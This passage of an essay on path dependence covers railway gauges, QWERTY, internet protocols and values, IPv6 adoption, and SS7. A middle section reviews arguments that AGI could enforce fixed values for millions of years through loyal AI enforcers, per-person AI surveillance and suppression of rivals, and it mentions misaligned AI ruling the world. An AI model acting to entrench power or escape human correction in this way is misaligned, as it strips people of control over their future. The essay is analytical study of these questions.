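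The southern railways could solve this problem together because they already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, formed in 1875 to keep up freight prices. Two lines to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. In July 1885 the cartel's railways decided to follow, and the next February they committed to a date. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard for trains to run through.

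*The Days They Changed the Gauge* describes how southern railway crews hammered in spikes for the new rail position well in advance, so that they had to move only one rail on the day of the change. About a week before, workers converted some 200 miles of track between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, and men from other divisions came to watch and help, according to Chest of Books' *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*. Early on 31 May 1886 the railways stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours crews narrowed 13,000 miles of track by three inches. The share of southern track that matched the national network rose from 29 per cent in 1885 to 92 per cent in 1887.

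Gross estimates that the work cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. The railways kept most of the benefit. On the shortest route, of about 500 miles, rail freight rose by around 50 per cent and steamship freight fell by 30 per cent. Gross found no sign that total shipments grew as a result, and the cartel did not cut its prices.

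The switch took two days, but American railways had begun using the five-foot gauge in the 1830s, so the incompatibility lasted about half a century. The South was also joining the dominant standard rather than replacing it. Railway experts tend to think wider gauges are better for speed, stability and carrying capacity, so the South may have switched to a technically worse gauge. The cartel that made the change possible was a price-fixing scheme of a kind Congress outlawed four years later.

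### Why famous cases mislead

The QWERTY keyboard is famous because it lasted, so it is a poor guide to how long standards usually last. Suppose a hundred standards dominate their markets in 1900, ninety disappear by 1920, and the other ten are still in use in 2000. A historian who studies only those ten will conclude that standards last a century, though most of the hundred disappeared within twenty years.

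Writers on lock-in have relied on very few cases. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found the keyboard or the video recorder cited as proof of lock-in in the *Harvard Law Review*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Independent*. David's *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) accepted that keyboards and railway gauges are not typical. They became standard long ago and are still in use, which makes them useful for explaining the idea, but David thought that most arrangements are disrupted more often, sometimes by politics and culture.

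The bias can also run the other way, because few people write about a dull standard that nobody has challenged in sixty years. A fairer test would list the standards that were dominant on a given date and follow them forward.

### David's reply

David conceded little else, and he thought the critics' main argument was circular. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. To David, this amounted to saying that markets cannot fail, because if they did, somebody would profit by correcting them. McCloskey's question has some force, since a company that size controls its own machines, and its inaction suggests that retraining isn't profitable now. But typists might still have been better off if the industry had chosen another layout in the 1890s.

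Liebowitz and Margolis also put the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a market failure. David replied that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best outcome when network effects are strong, so people who call the outcome efficient should have to show it. To prove their case, both sides would need to know how the rejected alternative would have turned out, which is very hard to establish.

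David's most useful objection is that the critics judge a path only by where it ended. Programmers who stored years as two digits caused the millennium bug, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to fix. At each stage, patching the old software usually looked cheaper than starting again, so every decision could be sensible even though the path as a whole was very expensive.

In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argued that path dependence and market failure can each occur without the other. David (2000) later wrote, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, that inefficiency was not what had drawn him to the subject.

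### Efficient standards and contested values

Liebowitz and Margolis judge efficiency by comparing total gains with total losses, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. A telephone network might save each of a million subscribers $3 a year by routing all calls through one exchange, where the police can easily listen in. A thousand journalists and dissidents would each pay $500 a year to avoid this. The $3 million saved exceeds their $500,000 loss, so by their test the design is efficient. But the size of the loss depends on what the journalists and dissidents can afford, and the calculation leaves out whether the police should have this power at all.

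An efficient standard may also be harder to replace. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, people abandon a bad standard because somebody can profit from the improvement. If two designs work equally well, but one gives control to the network's operator and the other to its users, nobody can profit this way unless enough users will pay extra for control. Economists would call this first-degree path dependence and consider it harmless, yet the operator could keep control for as long as the design lasts.

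People who object would have to rely on legislation or on pressure within the standards body, which are both nonmarket routes. In their 1998 encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz say that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, but that "in nonmarket contexts less is known."

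## The case that protocols do not hold values in place

Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether users can leave a bad standard. Another group of critics accepts that standards last but denies that the values built into them do. In their view, a protocol can stay in use for decades while those who run, regulate and use the network keep changing how the protocol affects people. Most of these critics study internet governance and are arguing with colleagues who hope to protect human rights by writing them into the internet's protocols.

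### Rights as a political achievement

Mueller and Badiei (2019), in *Requiem for a Dream*, start from the premise that human rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment". Phone calls, for example, are private if judges refuse to admit illegal recordings, the police obey the judges, and somebody can publish the story when the police don't. So two countries can buy the same telephone exchange and give their callers very different amounts of privacy.

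The same design can also serve opposite ends. In *A paper*, a 2021 post to an internet history mailing list, Carpenter wrote that any security feature with a legitimate use also has a criminal, a military and a repressive one. For example, encryption that hides a dissident from the police also hides an extortionist. In *Requiem for a Dream*, the Internet Governance Project, a research group, found a similar warning in the computer scientist David Clark's 2018 book *Designing an Internet*, that engineers who rebuilt the internet to be more trustworthy might end up helping governments watch and repress people.

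Designers also cannot foresee how people will use their work. According to Clark, the internet's designers were close to the military and intelligence agencies, and the only security problem they worried about was keeping messages secret. They assumed that people who communicated would trust each other, but most later users did not know whether they could. The Internet Governance Project concludes that nobody can know what a design will do to society until people use it.

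The designers were slow to settle even their own principles. In 1984 Clark and two colleagues set out the end-to-end principle, the rule that the network should only carry data, with other functions handled by the machines at its edges, but Clark left it out when he described the internet's design philosophy in 1988.

The point about foresight counts against anyone who hopes to build in a value on purpose, but much less against the claim that designs carry values. A design can favour people its engineers never thought about, as the readable server name favoured censors. A design that can serve both sides may still be far easier for one of them to use.

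### What the engineers intended

Badiei and Fidler (2021), in *The Would-Be Technocracy*, looked for political intentions in the history of the protocols that networks use to tell each other where to send traffic (EGP and its successor, BGP), the domain name system, and WHOIS, a public directory of who has registered which domain. They reject "design determinism" and ask scholars to study each protocol in its setting. They argue that to deliberately build rights into protocols, engineers would need a "superhuman" awareness of their own and other people's unconscious motives, and would have to work out which component of a protocol had caused which political effect.

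Carpenter agreed with that, but disputed their finding that the intentions behind the routing protocols are "opaque". Engineers knew that the internet needed BGP to cope with its expected growth, and large US government agencies required networks to be able to choose routes according to policy. Carpenter was less sure whether the designers of BGP's fourth version realised how much it would encourage market forces once commercial providers appeared. On this evidence, the engineers' technical purposes are fairly clear, but how well they understood the social consequences is in doubt. Carpenter also blamed the unintended effects of the domain name system mainly on how officials set up ICANN, whereas Malcic thought the naming hierarchy had helped to shape ICANN.

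People have sometimes predicted a protocol's consequences badly. In the same thread as Carpenter's post, John Levine described how members of a research group reviewed proposed standards for their effect on human rights. One proposal dealt with sending credentials, such as those a chartered bank might need to register for a banking service. The reviewers thought it was a way for oppressive governments to track their citizens. Levine was critical of the group, so his example may not be typical.

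ten Oever, Sullivan and Andersdotter (2017), in *On the Politics of Standards*, take a more moderate position. They list four views, ranging from technology as a neutral tool to protocols as inherently political, and recommend looking at the politics of individual standards instead of making a blanket claim. Sullivan later defended Badiei and Fidler on similar grounds, in a message that Kazemi (2021), in *A paper*, reproduces. Some protocols may have politics built in, Sullivan wrote, but the history of several of them is hard to square with the claim that all do.

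### Tussle

Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues offer an explanation in *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002) of why designs fail to settle such questions. They use "tussle" to describe parties with opposed interests each trying to bend the same network to their own ends. The internet's creators and early users had shared a goal, but by 2002 rights holders were trying to stop music lovers from exchanging recordings, and governments wanted to listen to conversations that people wanted to keep private. The Internet Governance Project remarks that political economists have studied this for centuries as distributional conflict.

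In a tussle, each side responds to the other's moves, and Clark and colleagues expected no final outcome. For example, some broadband companies banned customers from running a server at home unless they paid a higher business rate. A customer could respond by switching companies, if another was available, or by disguising the server's traffic. The company could then look for ways to detect the disguise.

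Clark and colleagues argue that engineers who try to dictate the result will fail, because whoever dislikes it will break the design or work around it. The early internet carried data between any two machines without interfering, which suited people who trusted each other. When that trust faded, many users wanted firewalls, which block whatever their owners have not permitted. Clark and colleagues call this "a total reversal of the Internet philosophy". Purists had by then complained about firewalls for more than ten years without getting rid of them.

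"Tussle in Cyberspace" advises engineers to design systems that allow different outcomes in different places, so that the fight takes place within the design. It also advises them to separate the things people fight over from the things they don't. Domain names both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes got mixed up with the naming of computers. The paper also recommends letting every party choose whom it deals with, as email does by letting people pick their mail servers.

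A design also needs somebody who gains from using it. Engineers specified ways to give some internet traffic better service than the rest, but the open, network-wide version never came into use. Clark and colleagues suggest that providers would have had to pay for the upgrade with no assurance of extra revenue, and that customers had no way to favour a provider that upgraded.

Encryption is a harder case, because it can defeat an observer outright. Customers can encrypt their traffic if a provider tries to control what they do. Competition would probably stop a commercial provider from retaliating, but a government with a monopoly network might refuse to carry encrypted data. Clark and colleagues concede that in that case "policy will probably trump technology". The government would at least have to be open about its policy.

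If this argument is right, a protocol's age is poor evidence that its values have lasted. The designs that survive are those that let outcomes vary, so a protocol may have lasted forty years because it never held anyone to a particular value.

### Whether to build values in at all

In 2010 Clark, Ian Brown and Dirk Trossen wrote a paper on whether engineers should embed specific values in the internet's architecture. Cath and Floridi (2016), in *The Design of the Internet's Architecture by the Internet Engineering Task Force*, quote its case for doing so: some values are universal, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is their most legitimate expression, and those values should be "baked into the architecture at design time". The case against is the tussle principle, which Clark had helped to formulate eight years earlier. Under that principle, the architecture should allow for many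 sets of values, because people will fight over any single set.

The disagreement depends largely on whether any value is universal enough to build into a protocol. Most legal systems have incorporated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they interpret it differently. Its Article 29 also lets the law limit rights for the sake of public order, morality and the rights of others. A judge can weigh those limits case by case, while engineers need a narrow, fixed definition so that their systems work together. People also disagree about which rights to include. Levine complained that the research group cared about free expression and anonymity but ignored the Declaration's protection of reputation, which an anonymous writer can easily damage.

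Cath and Floridi add two practical objections. The IETF has no mandate to make law for the people who use its protocols, and a government that dislikes the values in those protocols might abandon the shared standards and split the internet.

The tussle principle isn't neutral either. Clark and colleagues accept that one could call their preference for user choice a bias toward the little guy. They defend it by arguing that choice is a basic tool for dealing with tussle, but a government that wants its citizens to have less choice has little reason to agree.

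### The duty of standards bodies

Cath and Floridi think the IETF has a moral duty to bring its work into line with human rights, whether or not engineers want it. The internet increasingly affects whether people can exercise their rights, and the IETF's protocols determine what people can connect to and how. Because the IETF also has global reach and has already supported some rights, they argue that it can no longer choose which ones to support. Many of the engineers Cath interviewed in 2015 disagreed. One said that an ethical engineer would never write a procedure to destroy Baghdad, but would write one that could destroy any city and enter Baghdad as the target.

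Cath and Floridi drew on 30 interviews and more than 200 documents to identify three conditions under which values enter IETF protocols. Engineers need a clear technical reason, they must face no strong commercial or political resistance, and the value must fit their existing idea of an open, connected internet. The technical reason may be getting less important. In December 2015 the IETF approved error code 451, which tells visitors a web page is unavailable for legal reasons, although participants had disputed whether it had any technical use. The code works only if whoever is blocking the page cooperates.

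The need for weak resistance supports the sceptics more than Cath and Floridi acknowledge. If values enter protocols mainly where nobody powerful objects, their survival is weak evidence that the design keeps them there.

Cath and Floridi themselves stop short of recommending that human rights be built into protocols, partly because important companies and governments might leave the IETF. They recommend that engineers document each protocol's possible effects on these rights, as they already do for privacy and security. The research group working on this, which included Cath, later published the IRTF's *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, which is neither a standard nor an IETF product. In an earlier draft, Grover conceded that nobody can deduce a protocol's impact from its design alone. The group's influence seems modest. In 2021, Carpenter found two citations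 of its 2017 research document on Google Scholar.

### Tilting the playing field

In *Human rights in the balance*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Clark told engineers that they design the playing field and not the outcome of the game, but that they "can tilt the playing field". He added that their work is not value-neutral and that he strongly believes in the "values in design" movement.

He also warned that staying out of a dispute does not end it. The IETF declined in 2000 to write standards for wiretapping, but under American law telephone companies could meet their wiretapping obligations by following published industry standards. A group within 3GPP writes the interception standards for mobile networks.

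Politics can take away a legal right to privacy, but technical design can limit how much privacy people lose as a result. Suppose two countries forbid the police to listen to calls without a warrant, and each gives its police $1 million a year for interception. In the first, every call passes through a central exchange, and listening costs $1 a call. In the second, phones encrypt calls, so the police have to plant a device, at $1,000 a call. As long as the law holds, people in both countries have much the same privacy. If new governments repeal it, the police can listen to a million calls a year in the first country but only a thousand in the second. That limit might last only a few years, because a determined government could raise the budget or order phone makers to drop encryption.

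### When interests change

These views make different predictions about whether outcomes follow the design once the interests around it change.

| | Interests change, design stays | Design changes, interests stay |
|---|---|---|
| Early standards fix values | Outcomes stay as they were | Outcomes change |
| Protocols do not hold values | Outcomes follow the new interests | Outcomes barely move, because powerful parties find another way |
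| Design tilts the field | Outcomes follow the new interests, but late or only in part | Outcomes move most where nobody powerful resists |

Encrypting the server name was a small test of the right-hand column. Engineers changed the design, but Russia's interests had not changed, and it blocked the new version. Some users elsewhere gained protection. This fits the idea of a tilt better than either of the other views, though the evidence covers only a few years.

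The left-hand column is harder to test, because people whose interests change usually try to change the design as well. For example, when users lost trust in each other, they added firewalls, which altered how the network behaved. Researchers can still measure how long outcomes took to change after interests did, and how much money and effort the people who wanted the change spent. If outcomes catch up within a year or two, the design was not holding the value in place, but if they take twenty years, it held the value for most of a generation.

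## The case that advanced AI could hold values fixed as no standard has

Some philosophers and AI researchers think the history of past standards sets no upper limit on how long values could last, because advanced AI could remove the things that used to end them. In the past, rulers died, soldiers mutinied, neighbours invaded, and inventions upset the balance of power. An AI system doesn't age, and its owners could keep copies of it all over the world.

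Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the argument most fully in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that would pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

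### From a stored goal to a stable institution

Writing has preserved rules for thousands of years, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind as well as a text, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about hard cases. Later generations could then ask it about new cases.

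Extra copies would protect this record from damage. In 2022 Trammell, a reader of the Forethought paper, asked how much extra storage a billion years would require. Finnveden started from an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 flipped bits a day in every 100 billion. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer stored each bit three times and reset all three to the majority value once a day, an error would survive only if two of the three flipped on the same day. Even so, a petabyte of data would pick up a million or more errors over the billion years. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving intact. Keeping five such sets in different places, to guard against earthquakes and staff mistakes, would bring the total to 25 times the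 original storage.

Trammell worried that a civilisation spending 96 per cent of its storage on backups might lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection. The calculation assumes that bits fail independently and that the supply of electricity and new hardware continues. It also covers only damage to the data. An AI that governs anything has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its values even if the hardware never corrupts a bit.

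The institution would therefore check later systems against the original. When a hard case came up, it would start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. The institution could also give several copies the evidence in different orders, and if they disagreed, it would know that the briefing was affecting the verdict. To cancel out random drift, it could reset its working systems often and use majority votes.

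The last step is to prevent disruption. An institution with loyal AI soldiers, officials and workers could survive a mutiny or a general strike. It would mainly need to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping into space. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that computing power equal to a human brain's cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022, or about $88,000 a year, which is far more than the average person in the world produces. But they also report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. After one more decade at those rates, each watcher would cost roughly $300 to $15,000 a year.

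Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and disruption are solid, but are less sure about aligning the AI and preventing drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop growing and inventing and so face few new situations.

### MacAskill's mechanisms and estimate

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill builds on this work and describes an AI-enforced constitution as one of several mechanisms that would give people more control over the future. Immortality is another, because rulers who never died would not have to hand power to successors. People could also choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps of their own children, so that each generation endorsed the values of the last. They might even alter their own minds, for example to become incapable of doubting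 a religion.

Other mechanisms would reduce disruption. Once people had discovered every major technology, no new invention would upset the existing order. A single dominant power would face no rivals. And if defence became much easier than attack, whoever held territory first could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks defence might have this advantage between star systems.

Immortality may matter less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Presumably, most dictators lose power before they would die of old age.

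MacAskill doesn't think a regime would need all these mechanisms at the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all, so it would have to become more secure over time to be very likely to last.

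MacAskill considers Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in the best available, but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, the winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, yet the long-run future could still depend on which country won. MacAskill looks for effects that depend on the course history took, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse.

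MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and the odds are now even. If the variance falls by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 would typically put the odds at about 79 to 21, one way or the other. That would be a large shift for one century, but the outcome would still be uncertain. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it depends on rapid progress in AI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI capabilities, would start within ten years at over one in three.

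The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts the case for persistence but finds no evidence that we can predict how persistence would affect the future's value. Immortal people, for example, might entrench their mistakes or live long enough to learn from them. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone trying to improve the distant future, but it doesn't affect whether values would last.

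### Aligning an AI to a fixed text

An AI-enforced constitution depends on four conditions. Engineers must be able to align an AI reliably to a fixed text. One power must dominate, or rivals must sign a binding treaty. The text must keep its meaning, and the people in charge must want to keep the text. If each condition were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent.

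Michael Plant, another reader of the Forethought paper, saw a tension in the first premise, because many people who worry about AI say that alignment will fail, while this argument depends on its success. Finnveden replied that the paper claims only that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort. A dominant institution would also have an easier task than a company racing its competitors, because it could make do with human-level AI, test it for as long as it liked, and ban anything less safe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will end up ruling the world, so rejecting this premise doesn't imply that ordinary human politics would continue.

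The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he notes that companies, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, but their values often change. Software is immortal too, he says, and it "consistently rots". A stored program doesn't decay by itself, but it stops working because the machines and tasks around it change or because programmers keep editing it. An institution could forbid the editing, but its AI would then suit the world less well every decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that a sufficiently determined institution could stop the world from changing too.

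The goals may also be muddled to begin with. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) argues that human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them in an AI is unlikely to be coherent. If two clauses of an AI's constitution conflict, preserving both perfectly doesn't settle which one the AI should follow.

### A dominant power or a binding treaty

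*AGI and Lock-in* describes a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that this assumes something close to world peace, which he thinks is utopian at a time of rising stress from climate change. He adds that writing produced an explosion of new ideas as well as preserving old ones. Exact copies of AI systems, which are easy to make, could also preserve hundreds of rival sets of values unless somebody had the power to suppress them. The argument that a single set of values would last therefore depends heavily on the premise that most major powers would agree to the institution.

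One country could also come to dominate without anyone's agreement. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power indefinitely, and says it is deeply uncertain whether powerful AI could provide one. Hanson doubts that any one AI will race ahead of everyone else, and finds it easy to imagine many immortal powers competing.

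In *Weak point in most important century lock-in* (2021), Holden Karnofsky reviewed the forces that undid past regimes. He thought technology could greatly weaken most of them, including ageing, generational change, natural events and rulers' limited ability to monitor their subjects. He considered military competition the most likely to survive, but thought even its result might be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings taking over most of the galaxy. Those beings' values would have won through competition, whatever the founders wanted, so the early choices would not have lasted.

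Rivals could instead sign a treaty and have AI enforce it. Each side would need proof that all the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, once researchers can read an AI's goals from its internal workings. A moratorium on superintelligence is arguably a simpler deal, yet *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists the lack of ways to verify AI agreements among the obstacles to one. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in MacAskill's series, said in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that nobody should expect binding international treaties on space to hold.

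If both routes fail, a country could still entrench a constitution within its own borders, but the constitution would last only as long as the country could defend itself.

### Keeping the meaning of the text

Wei Dai, commenting on the Forethought paper, imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal is to maximise happiness. One of its AI systems discovers an argument that a certain design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw widespread in that civilisation. The civilisation now pursues something else, even though the stored goal hasn't changed and every system is still trying to follow it. Consulting the original mind wouldn't help if it had the same flaw.

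Finnveden largely agreed. He suggested that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. Or it could be "unreasonably conservative", restricting most AI systems to narrow jobs and letting none do anything that looked like philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea. Dai doubted that a society could stop philosophy without also stopping technology, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions. Dai also argued that how much value lock-in would sacrifice matters more than whether it is feasible, since few people would want to use it if the only workable method threw away 99 per cent of the future's potential value.

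This premise is probably the hardest to defend, because better engineering doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the founders tell an AI in 2040 to preserve democracy, and in 2240 somebody asks whether each digital copy of a person should have a vote. The original AI would first have to learn two hundred years of history, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its answer. Briefing several copies of the AI differently would reveal some of that influence, but it wouldn't show which answer the founders would have given.

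### The will to keep it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. But they and Karnofsky point out that a society that declines to lock itself in will keep getting chances to do so, while one that does may never get to reconsider. If the chance of lock-in were one in a thousand each year, it would be 63 per cent over a thousand years. This assumes that people never get better at resisting the temptation.

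MacAskill argues that rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs, and sometimes succeeded. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Governments might also build tools of control for better reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, notes that surveillance could help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup.

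The Cathar case shows that rulers will suppress other people's values, but not that they will give up the power to change their own minds. A dictator who kept the right to amend the constitution would have an obedient state, but the state's values would be only as stable as the dictator's.

Some people might have good reasons to want limited lock-in, such as a permanent ban on certain weapons, with everything else left to voters. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect open debate and limit competition could itself freeze values in place. MacAskill seems aware of the danger. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he warned against locking in today's best guesses and said a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor building superintelligence.

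### Enforcement by AI and dominance in a market

All four premises concern enforcement by AI systems that do not yet exist. Values could also spread because many people choose the same AI product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that if persuasive AI systems become widespread, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which ones they use most. As an example, it suggests that if AI systems had been trained in the 1960s, they would have had moral defects that many people then would not have noticed.

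Only this second route resembles a standards contest, because switching costs and network effects would keep users in place and nobody would punish them for leaving. The history of standards is therefore relevant evidence about market dominance, but very weak evidence about AI enforcement, because no standards body has ever had an army that could stop people from building a rival.

The two routes also differ in who can change the values. Anthropic, an AI company, published a revised constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. A column in Reason (2026) called Anthropic's control over the document "enlightened absolutism", because the company writes, interprets and enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Claude's values could change overnight even if it kept all its users. The AI-enforced constitution described in *AGI and Lock-in* could be designed so that even its founders couldn't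 amend it.

Market dominance could still lead to enforcement. MacAskill says the dominant power could be a company. But the company would need more than a large market share. Its systems would have to control the police and the army, and governments would have to lose the ability to replace those systems.

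## How long dominant technical choices last

The views described so far differ on how long designs survive, whatever values they carry. In Arthur's model, a design that has won its market stays dominant until something external displaces it. Liebowitz and Margolis expect users to leave once a rival is worth the cost of switching. The critics who doubt that protocols preserve values can accept either view. Telephone and internet networks are a good test because engineers have often known for decades that a design in daily use was inadequate.

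### The 32-bit address

Every machine on the internet needs an address, and the Internet Protocol sets its format. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), a comparison of internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, dates version 4 of the protocol, IPv4, to September 1981. IPv4 addresses have 32 binary digits, which limits their number to about 4.3 billion.

The shortage appeared while the internet was still tiny. By 1990 the internet was doubling every year, and Huston (2025), in *How We Measure*, reports that at that pace it would have run out of mid-sized address blocks in 1994. This was partly because a network could only get a block of 256, 65,536 or about 16.8 million addresses. A university with 2,000 machines needed more than the smallest block, so it took the next size up and left 97 per cent unused. The IETF dropped the fixed sizes, which delayed the shortage without changing the address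 itself.

Around 1992 the IETF also studied how many devices a successor to IPv4 would have to support. Huston (2026) notes in *IP Addresses through 2025* that today's number of connected devices falls within the range it predicted. Engineers have known for more than thirty years that IPv4 addresses would run out, though those who designed the protocol in 1981 may have had no way of knowing.

The IETF published the first specification of IPv6, the replacement for IPv4, in December 1995. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. But an IPv4 packet has room only for 32-bit sender and destination addresses, so a machine that understands only IPv4 cannot reply to one that has only an IPv6 address. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that engineers looked for a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged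 and found none that worked. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to run both versions or put a translator between them.

### Sharing one address

Meanwhile, engineers developed network address translation, which lets several devices share one of the old addresses. A home router gives each device a private address that works only on the home network. When a laptop asks for a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, labels the connection with a port number, and records the private address and port number in a table. When the page comes back, the router looks up the port number and sends the data to the laptop. Port numbers have 16 binary digits, so one public address can support about 65,000 simultaneous connections to a single server, and more if the connections go to different servers. Many internet providers now use the same method to share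 one address among large numbers of customers.

A machine outside the house can't normally start a connection to the laptop, because the table has no entry for it until the laptop sends something. IPv4 survived partly because people gave up one of its original properties, that any machine could reach any other. APNIC adds that people who say IPv4 works fine overlook how much complicated equipment now keeps it going.

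The shortage of IPv4 addresses also matters less than it once did because people reach most services by name rather than by numerical address. The notes to APNIC's PING podcast attribute the slow spread of IPv6 partly to this change and to the rise of content distribution networks, which deliver popular sites from servers near the user.

### Costs before benefits

IPv6 offered little beyond more addresses, so a network that still had enough gained almost nothing by adopting it. Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, describes three groups that each had reason to wait for the others. Internet providers had plenty of IPv4 addresses and no customers asking for IPv6. Websites had few IPv6 visitors to gain. Equipment and software makers saw little demand and invested little, so IPv6 worked badly, which gave providers another reason to delay.

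In 2009, fourteen years after the first specification, IPv6 was running on 515 of about 23,000 networks, or 2 per cent. Barely 40 per cent of the websites in Guérin's measurements worked as well over IPv6 as over IPv4. That share of websites reached 80 per cent by 2013. By then spare IPv4 addresses were running out and had begun to cost significant sums, some governments had required IPv6, and IPv6 software had matured.

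*Architectural innovation* (2012) models this kind of delay as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that upgrading costs a provider 3 and brings in 8 if the websites upgrade too, but nothing if they don't. The provider can expect to gain only if it thinks the websites are more than 37.5 per cent likely to upgrade, and a cautious provider will want better odds. The upgrade can therefore stall even when everyone would prefer that all upgrade.

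Providers could adopt IPv6 without giving up IPv4, and a network running both could still reach everybody. Even so, the expense of running a second system was enough to hold most networks back for fifteen years. Newer companies had less reason to wait. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile company with no old IPv4 business to protect, which built its network around IPv6 because it was cheaper to run overall.

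### Half of Google's users after thirty years

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.10 per cent of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. APNIC's figure for the following month was 42 per cent. The Internet Society's average across APNIC, Cloudflare, Facebook and Google was 43 per cent.

These figures measure different things. Google counts its own users, and a reader of APNIC's article pointed out that this leaves out China. APNIC places small tests in online advertisements, weights the results by each country's internet population, and counts everyone whose device can fetch a page over IPv6. APNIC's *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025) separates these "capable" users from those whose devices choose IPv6 when a site offers both IPv4 and IPv6.

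None of the figures measures how many networks have switched off IPv4. The Internet Architecture Board, which gives the IETF long-range technical direction, lists retiring an old protocol and deploying a new one as separate kinds of transition. Another of APNIC's readers estimated that both the Google and APNIC measures have grown by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. If that continued, Google's would reach 90 per cent in about 2038 and APNIC's in about 2040. By then IPv4 would be nearly sixty years old and probably still in use.

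The share also varied widely between countries. It was 73 per cent in France and 10 per cent in Spain, 72 per cent in India and 4 per cent in Egypt. Everyone had the same two protocols to choose from, so the differences must come from what companies and governments did with them.

### A signalling system built on trust

Telephone companies still use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a set of protocols slightly older than IPv4, to tell each other how to connect a call, where a roaming phone is, and where to deliver a text message. The ITU's telephone committee published the first version in 1980, when most countries had a single phone company, usually owned by the state. The engineers assumed that anyone on the signalling network was a trustworthy carrier. SS7 has no built-in way to check that whoever requests a phone's location is entitled to it.

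Governments later opened their telephone markets to competition, and some carriers leased SS7 access to outside firms. In 2014 German researchers showed that someone in another country with such access could track phones and intercept calls. In 2017 thieves used SS7 to redirect the text messages that German banks sent to confirm transfers, and emptied customers' accounts.

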